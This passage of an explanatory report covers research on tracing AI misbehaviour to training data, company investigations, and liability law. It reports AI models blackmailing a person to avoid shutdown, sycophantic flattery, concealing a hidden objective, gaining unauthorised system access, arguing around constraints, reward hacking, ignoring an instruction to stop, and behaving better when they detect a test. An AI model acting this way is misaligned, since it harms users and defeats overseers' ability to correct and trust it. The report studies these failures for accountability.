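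The researchers found larger differences when they trained on small parts of the data. They sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a model on each. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points less. In the groups between, misalignment mostly fell as influence fell, so the scores were informative for ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. Some of the difference may reflect how well the models learned to give bad advice at all. When the researchers trained on only the least influential fifth, the rate of bad career advice fell from about 95% to just under 80%.

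One of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who asked for advanced training. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities like these, but choosing training data by those ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. They have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

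### When a classifier does as well

That experiment was a hard test for WildGuard because every example was bad. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, filtering with WildGuard changed misalignment about as much as filtering with EK-FAC. A developer who suspects that an otherwise sound dataset contains some harmful text can therefore reasonably start with a classifier like WildGuard, which needs no gradients.

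A second experiment favours classifiers more strongly. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model on the rest.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
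|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 97% | 0% |

The language model did best just by recognising bad advice. But finding more bad examples doesn't necessarily mean finding the ones that contribute most to misalignment. The method based on shifts in internal activity removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment.

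### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated their test on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned, and removing the most influential fifth of the training examples always left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the influence rankings often differed between models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

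The models' disagreement over which examples were influential affected the results of retraining. When the researchers used another model's scores to filter OLMo's data, the difference in effect between removing the most and least influential examples was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families.

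The researchers don't know why the rankings differ. One plausible reason is that an example changes a model only to the extent that the model doesn't already predict it, and these models had learned different things before fine-tuning. If the lender moved its assistant to a new base model, it would have to recalculate the scores, because a list of harmful conversations based on the old model's scores might miss the ones that mattered most to the new model.

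### Scoring examples against a concept

Influence scores for a particular answer can favour training examples that merely share its wording or subject. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and mentioning identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

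Concept Influence uses a direction in the model's internal activity, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers compare these numbers for malicious and ordinary answers to find a direction that separates the two, which they label "evil". The method then puts the gradient of the model's activity along this direction into the influence formula, in place of the gradient of one answer.

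They also derived two shortcuts. The vector filter measures how far a training example's activity lies in the chosen direction. Projection difference starts with that measurement and subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have given anyway. If a training answer measures 3 and the model's own answer measures 2.8, the difference is only 0.2, so the example would teach the model little new.

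Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, then retrained it after filtering the data. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems. On all four datasets, filtering with Concept Influence changed the model's "evil" score more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. On the insecure code dataset, the model scored about 1 out of 100 when trained on the full mixture and roughly ten times as high when trained on only the most influential examples.

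The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while each gradient-based method took about 20 minutes. It performed competitively when the training data resembled the test questions, as with offensive opinions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like malice.

The vector filter did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. These "evil" scores are all very low, so the practical gain in safety was small.

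In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues also found harmful examples hidden among harmless ones by comparing internal activity. They tested the same method, representation-gradient tracing, on factual errors by planting 100 false statements, including the claim that silver's chemical symbol is Na, among 900 ordinary examples. When a model repeated one of these errors, at least 90% of the ten highest-ranked examples were planted ones. The method could also highlight the word "Na" within them.

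Models trained without the planted statements never made these errors, so the statements as a group certainly caused them. But the researchers checked the rankings against their own labels and did not retrain without the top-ranked examples, so the test doesn't show whether the method can identify which of the 100 statements contributed most to the errors.

### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

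Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, noticed that OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with certain harmful requests that an earlier version refused. Its paper *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates this unintended change. The change appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the accepted one over the rejected one.

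The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two versions differed. They measured the difference in internal activity between the new and old answers, and averaged these differences into a single direction, the probe. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused, so the labels may have been swapped.

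| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None on the three tests used |
| Swap their accepted and rejected labels | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Leave out data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | None in mathematics |

The probe beat both a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity, except when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Once built, it cost about $30 to run, compared with about $320 and $500 for the other two methods.

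The largest improvement came from leaving out whole sources. This may have removed a different amount of data, so the comparison is not exact, but the result is another reason to record which model wrote each answer. It is also easier to assign responsibility among four data suppliers than across 30,000 separate pairs.

### Habits that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary behaviours. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, including using bold type, arguing both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Of the seven behaviours, only refusing harmful requests fell clearly more than it did when examples were removed at random.

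Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", so removing 10% should have been more than enough if those phrases had taught the habit. Deleting the symbols for bold type from the entire training set also did not make the model use bold less often. Most of the habits appeared even when the researchers trained only on programming problems.

They suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any conversational training would bring out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of OLMo, which fits this explanation. They used a shortened form of fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for the full process. But *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites a similar result from a study of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In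 that study, the cause was spread so widely that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data.

Refusal may be different because specific examples teach it. A model trained only on programming began to refuse when Rosser and Lee also trained it on the examples most associated with refusal. The fault Goodfire traced was also a change in refusal, so Goodfire's success may not extend to other kinds of behaviour.

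Narrow behaviours can also be traced to training examples. Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, sometimes rejects true statements. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced this to about 250 training examples that correctly reject false claims in the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model had learned to respond to the form of the question rather than the truth of its premise.

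Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them reduced the error, and so did adding questions of the same form about true inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The original 250 examples were accurate and taught something useful, so no classifier would have flagged them as harmful, and adding examples is often a better fix than removing them.

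### Reinforcement learning

Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving extra reward when the model responded to one made-up word with an answer containing another, "QZXBT". In a closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining lowered the rate of this behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and Nautiyal asked whether attribution methods could find them.

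The methods identified the right answers more than four times as often as chance, but a ranking based only on the size of each training step's gradient, with no information about the behaviour, did about equally well. All of these methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model at all. When Nautiyal scored individual answers instead, the results changed from one training run to the next. On one model, a method appeared to work but failed when Nautiyal generated new answers. A developer who ran such a test only once could easily blame the wrong data.

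### Tracing a mechanism in pretraining

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ran removal tests on pretraining data. This was feasible because they used models with 14 to 160 million parameters and changed the data only during a short period of training. They traced induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, rather than a harmful behaviour. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Ms" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely.

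The researchers calculated each training passage's influence on these heads alone. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' development, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random passages had almost no effect. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as computer markup or the same few letters repeated, and an engineer reading the data would probably have dismissed them as junk.

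The heads eventually reached about the same strength whichever passages the researchers removed or duplicated, and they continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the passages during the critical period. The influential passages only affected how soon the heads formed. If harmful tendencies develop in the same way, a developer who removed the most influential text might only delay them.

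### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, chose to study text about AI systems in advance instead of searching for influential examples. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters with different amounts of that text. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might come to behave the same way.

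The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and for these they generated thousands of documents about similar situations to add to the training data. Other scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
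|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra text made up only about 1% of the training data. Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised answers. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker, because adding them raised misalignment by six points on the article questions and not at all on the others.

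The benefit of the good examples lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on additional good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on additional bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

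This design gives good causal evidence about a whole category of text, but none about any one document in it. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Anthropic tested a harder case in 2025 with an auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give whatever answers reward models score highly, even where the scoring is flawed, and to conceal this aim. Some of the training data was invented documents describing such flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

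Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and they discovered the objective using techniques that included searching the data. The fourth team could only put questions to the model and did not discover the objective.

The game supports giving auditors access to training data, but it cannot show how much the data helped, because the successful teams also had the model's parameters. The data was also unusually revealing, since the invented documents described the flaws in plain English. Searching it would have been much less useful if the objective had come from data like the lists of numbers that passed on a preference for owls.

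### From experiments to large models

Most of these tests involved fine-tuning small models. None of the models retrained on filtered data had more than 14 billion parameters, and in most of the experiments the researchers already knew which examples were bad. Developers of large commercial models don't have that knowledge, so they can't use it to check a ranking.

This gap is hard to close because retraining takes so much computation. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end processor. Repeating one condition 12 times, as Paulo and colleagues did for fine-tuning, would take 240,000 hours, or about 27 years on one such processor.

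## What have developers found when they traced failures in released models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have traced several failures in their released models to rewards that favoured the wrong answers and to gaps in training. Neither company named a single document as the cause of any of these failures. Developers have the full training data, the reward scores and copies of each model from different stages of training, which most outside researchers lack. But retraining a large model is expensive, so most of these investigations relied on less direct evidence.

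### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

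The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

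An internet trend of mentioning goblins would have affected all the personalities more evenly. But these figures could not separate the effect of the Nerdy prompt from that of training, since an instruction to be playful might produce some mentions of goblins by itself.

OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. Comparing answers to the same task was sensible because fantasy stories, for example, are likely to mention goblins and might also score higher for other reasons.

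The answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in general, not because they mentioned goblins. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the same answer again would test this. The difference matters for repairing the reward, but the model would have learned to write about goblins either way.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when training the model with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without the prompt. The company found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if mentions had doubled from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt, they would also have roughly doubled without it, from 0.05% to 0.1%. This is plausible because the same parameters produce answers with and without the prompt, so a training step that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can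 make it more likely after others.

The habit also spread through text written by the models themselves. Developers often fine-tune models on answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of those answers contained goblins, and fine-tuning on them made the model write about goblins even more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

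OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress the mentions.

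The concentration in one personality, the scores and the trend during training are together good evidence that the reward contributed. The evidence on the fine-tuning data is weaker, because finding goblins there shows only that the model could have learned the habit from that data. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward while keeping everything else the same. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a later model free of goblins would not show how much each change had helped.

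### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI was less certain about an earlier and more serious failure. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It first said, in a post quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised that post as thin but compared the fuller account published on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

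OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a sycophantic ChatGPT update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

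A small change in the balance between two rewards can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 points and the flattering one 9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
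| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

At 30%, training still favours honesty. At 40%, it favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change may have played a part. Restoring an older model gives strong evidence that something in the update made the chatbot worse, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI had tested the changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But its release process had no sycophancy test, so those results could not show whether a change made the model slightly more sycophantic. OpenAI could have later measured sycophancy with each change added separately, but it reports no such comparison.

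*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. It also reports that the March version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, and that the company kept it because going back further would have sacrificed gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, the April changes made an existing problem worse, and its original cause is still unexplained.

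The decision to release the update is much easier to trace than the cause of the model's behaviour. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call", an admission that doesn't depend on whether the thumbs-up signal did any harm.

### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests

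Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in invented scenarios that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model had access to a company's email and learned that a man who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. The models sometimes threatened to expose him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's bad behaviour in these scenarios. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it. Training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

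The developers concluded that the failure was largely due to a gap between the model's safety training and the scenarios where it failed. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted by itself with tools such as email. The developers suspect that the model treated each scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes.

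To test this, they first changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and that the model relied more on pretraining when playing someone else. But it still misbehaved often when called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

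The researchers then took a base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained it on 14 million tokens of new stories in which AIs behaved well. Although the stories did not focus on blackmail, the model misbehaved significantly less after the usual chat training. In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

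Developers also tried adding different examples to Claude Sonnet 4's fine-tuning. They averaged the results over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples added | Amount in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
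| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and the model only offers guidance, were by far the most efficient, even though they looked least like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%.

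### Does a successful fix prove the cause?

When developers suspect that a failure was caused by something missing, a natural test is to add it. If the model stops blackmailing people after better safety training, then the lack of that training was a cause, in the sense that the blackmail would not have happened with it. But a fix can work without showing where a behaviour came from. For example, copying the fee from each customer's contract stopped the loan assistant's false answers, but did not show that old conversations had caused them.

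The Claude experiments show convincingly that the safety training was inadequate, but what it lacked is less clear. Anthropic concluded that it had too few examples with tools, yet the advice that worked so well involved no tools. A more direct test added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools to existing safety exercises, though the tools were never useful for the task. The model then improved faster on the scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues describe the difference as small, and the varied prompts may account for some of it.

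Their evidence against the other two explanations is also uneven. They found that models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, including a model that had received none of the new documents. If the safety training had been encouraging blackmail, more of it should have made the models' behavior worse. But this experiment used only harmlessness exercises, so it barely tests whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had a bad side effect.

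No one removed the stories about treacherous AI from Claude's pretraining data and retrained it, so the idea that they affected its behavior remains an inference. It is plausible, since Tice and colleagues found that much smaller models made fewer misaligned choices when most text about AI was left out of their pretraining data.

A fix can even make the cause harder to find. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues therefore trust a fix more when it also improves behaviour in tests that do not resemble the training. They say they do not fully understand why some of their fixes work, such as why models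 learn the constitution better from documents about it than from chat.

### No definitive cause for Mythos 5

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing its task.

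Anthropic corrected its July explanation that Claude appeared to have acted because it believed its targets were simulated. It now accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic looked for the cause in reinforcement learning but found no definitive one. It used a language model to scan training episodes (single attempts at a task) for cases where Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. The scan flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 reasoned that the tests would not check whether it had followed a rule, and in only 0.5% it reasoned that the situation was not real.

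A separate scan looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because its surroundings were simulated. These occurred in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in flawed computer tasks with no working solution. In one, the model used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket and reasoned that this was acceptable in a test environment; the environment was in fact simulated. Anthropic suspects that models trained mainly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

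Since these behaviours did not become more common during training, Anthropic concludes that its training tasks probably did not encourage them directly. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a behaviour can become rarer overall while a few tasks still reward it. A more direct test would be to compare the rewards for answers to the same task, as OpenAI did for the goblins.

The mild cases may also have little to do with the severe one. The first scan flagged about 2.5 to 3% of episodes for both Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos 5.1, but the finished models behaved very differently. Anthropic scored finished models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6, while Opus 4.6 had averages of up to 5.9, among the worst of the models tested.

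### The training that Anthropic left out

A decision made before release gave Anthropic a better lead. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on a few new tasks designed to teach limits. In one, the model faced a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second trained without these tasks. Anthropic had little evidence that they helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions.

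The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between other training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake, and thinks it likely contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

To test this, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a new branch from it with a larger set of such tasks.

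| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | About 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | About 4.1 |
| New branch with more of the tasks | About 2.8 |

This is the closest either company came to the retraining tests used in research, because both branches started from the same parameters. It supports the claim that the omission mattered. But the score was already 5.2 at the checkpoint, and further training reduced it in both branches. The missing tasks therefore help explain why Anthropic did not remove more of the bias, but not where the bias came from. The new branch also used a broader set of tasks than Anthropic had left out, and one branch is not enough to measure how much the result would vary between runs.

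Biased reasoning may not be the whole explanation either. Opus 4.6 scored worse on biased reasoning than Mythos 5, yet it took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs of a simulated security exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task as intended, explains much of the difference between its models in some other tests.

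### What outside investigators could test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic published a second assessment about that case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report by AISI.

AISI could change the model's input but not how Anthropic had trained it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its earlier work and resumed the task in a simulator. They added up to 16 statements indicating that a person the model was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. With all the statements included, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs, although when asked directly it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. A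 lack of information in the input was therefore not the main problem. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction to stop, the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

This is the same kind of replay the lender's engineer used, and it leaves the same question open. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps complete the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training process, and they recommend further research by people who have that information.

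They also question how much of the improvement in newer Claude models is real. Later models wrote more often that they might be in an alignment test, and generally behaved well when they did. A low rate of harmful behaviour could therefore reflect better training or a better ability to recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis found that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about how this awareness changes the models' behaviour.

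The same doubt applies to Anthropic's experiment with the two branches. If the extra tasks made the model better at recognising tests, that may explain some of the fall from 4.1 to 2.8. To find out, researchers would need to compare the branches on scenarios that neither model recognises as a test, and such scenarios are becoming harder to create.

### Why the causes were not single documents

The two OpenAI cases involved rewards, and the two Anthropic cases involved missing or unsuitable training. All four failures were broad tendencies, which are harder to trace than a false fact, such as the wrong cutoff date in Ai2's fine-tuning examples, or an altered prompt, such as the one xAI blamed for Grok's replies.

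Another reason is that researchers naturally test explanations their company can act on, such as a reward it can remove or a set of exercises it can add. OpenAI, for example, didn't need to know which playful answer first mentioned a goblin. The published cases are also few and selective, since companies choose which investigations to publish, so we can't tell from them how often developers look for a cause and find nothing.

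### Who noticed, who decided and who was named

Users and employees noticed two of the problems before the companies had a test for them. The accounts differ in how much they reveal about who made the decisions.

| Case | Who noticed | Decision that the company regrets | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Users, a safety researcher and other employees | None stated, since it created the reward's effect unknowingly | None in OpenAI's account |
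| Sycophancy | Expert testers before release, users afterwards | Releasing the update despite the testers' doubts | None in OpenAI's account, but the New York Times named the head of ChatGPT |
| Blackmail | Anthropic's staff, in tests during training | None stated | The researchers who investigated |
| Biased reasoning | Anthropic's staff in a later review, and AISI | Leaving out the tasks that taught limits | The researchers who investigated |

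Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the GPT-4o update, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too eager to validate users. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, and Anthropic also used "we" for the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5. Naming the researchers who studied a failure gives readers someone to ask about the evidence, but those researchers are not necessarily the system's owners.

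In all four cases the company investigated its own product. It controlled the training records and decided what to publish, so it could have emphasised a harmless technical cause over a bad decision. Some findings are more credible because they embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's admission that it left out useful training partly because employees preferred the other version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information it did not have to reveal. But he points out that the company overlooked unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

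Outside checks have so far been done on the company's terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked from that report alone and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

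For the security incidents, Anthropic has given METR much wider access. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides can extend it. The wider access should help METR check how Anthropic chose between the two versions of Mythos 5. To check whether the missing tasks caused the behaviour, METR would also need Anthropic to train more branches, with and without the original tasks, and let METR choose the tests.

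## What can a user claim when the cause cannot be traced?

OpenAI and Anthropic could not say for certain why some of their models had failed, even with their own training records. A user who goes to court has far less evidence. The claim can still succeed, as Moffatt's did against Air Canada, because compensation mostly depends on the link between the output and the user's loss.

The type of liability determines what else the user must prove. Under fault-based liability, the user must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, though the user usually still has to prove that the product was defective. Under either type, a court may apply rebuttable presumptions, which are facts it accepts unless the other side disproves them.

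### A company held to its chatbot's words

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt won a claim against the airline at the Civil Resolution Tribunal for negligent misrepresentation, which requires proof of fault. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Each point had to be more likely than not.

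The tribunal inferred negligence without knowing how the chatbot worked. It relied on two facts: the chatbot visibly contradicted another page of the same website, and Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. The tribunal called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada lost on two points because it did not provide evidence. It relied on terms in its contract but did not produce them, so the tribunal rejected that defence. It also disputed the amount without showing what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal therefore assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline (an "adverse inference") and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

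This was a small claim decided on written submissions, and it does not bind other courts. The error was also easy to recognise because the company had published the correct policy, which users could reach in one click. A user would find it harder to show that a company was careless if its chatbot misled them about something the company had never published.

The woman with the £9,000 loan could bring a similar claim, since her contract contradicted the loan assistant, but she would have difficulty showing a loss. Damages for misrepresentation put people in the position they would have been in without the false statement. If she would have repaid early anyway, she would still have owed the £180 fee. The lender's voluntary refund was therefore worth more to her than a lawsuit might have been.

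### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. The new directive makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own name on a system someone else built. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

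Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the general public may expect. A warning cannot by itself make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not by itself protect a company. The directive's preamble also addresses the responsibility gap, the worry that nobody controls what a learning machine does. It says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

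Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied them yet. The 1985 law still governs older products. But an older AI system counts as a new product once an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it.

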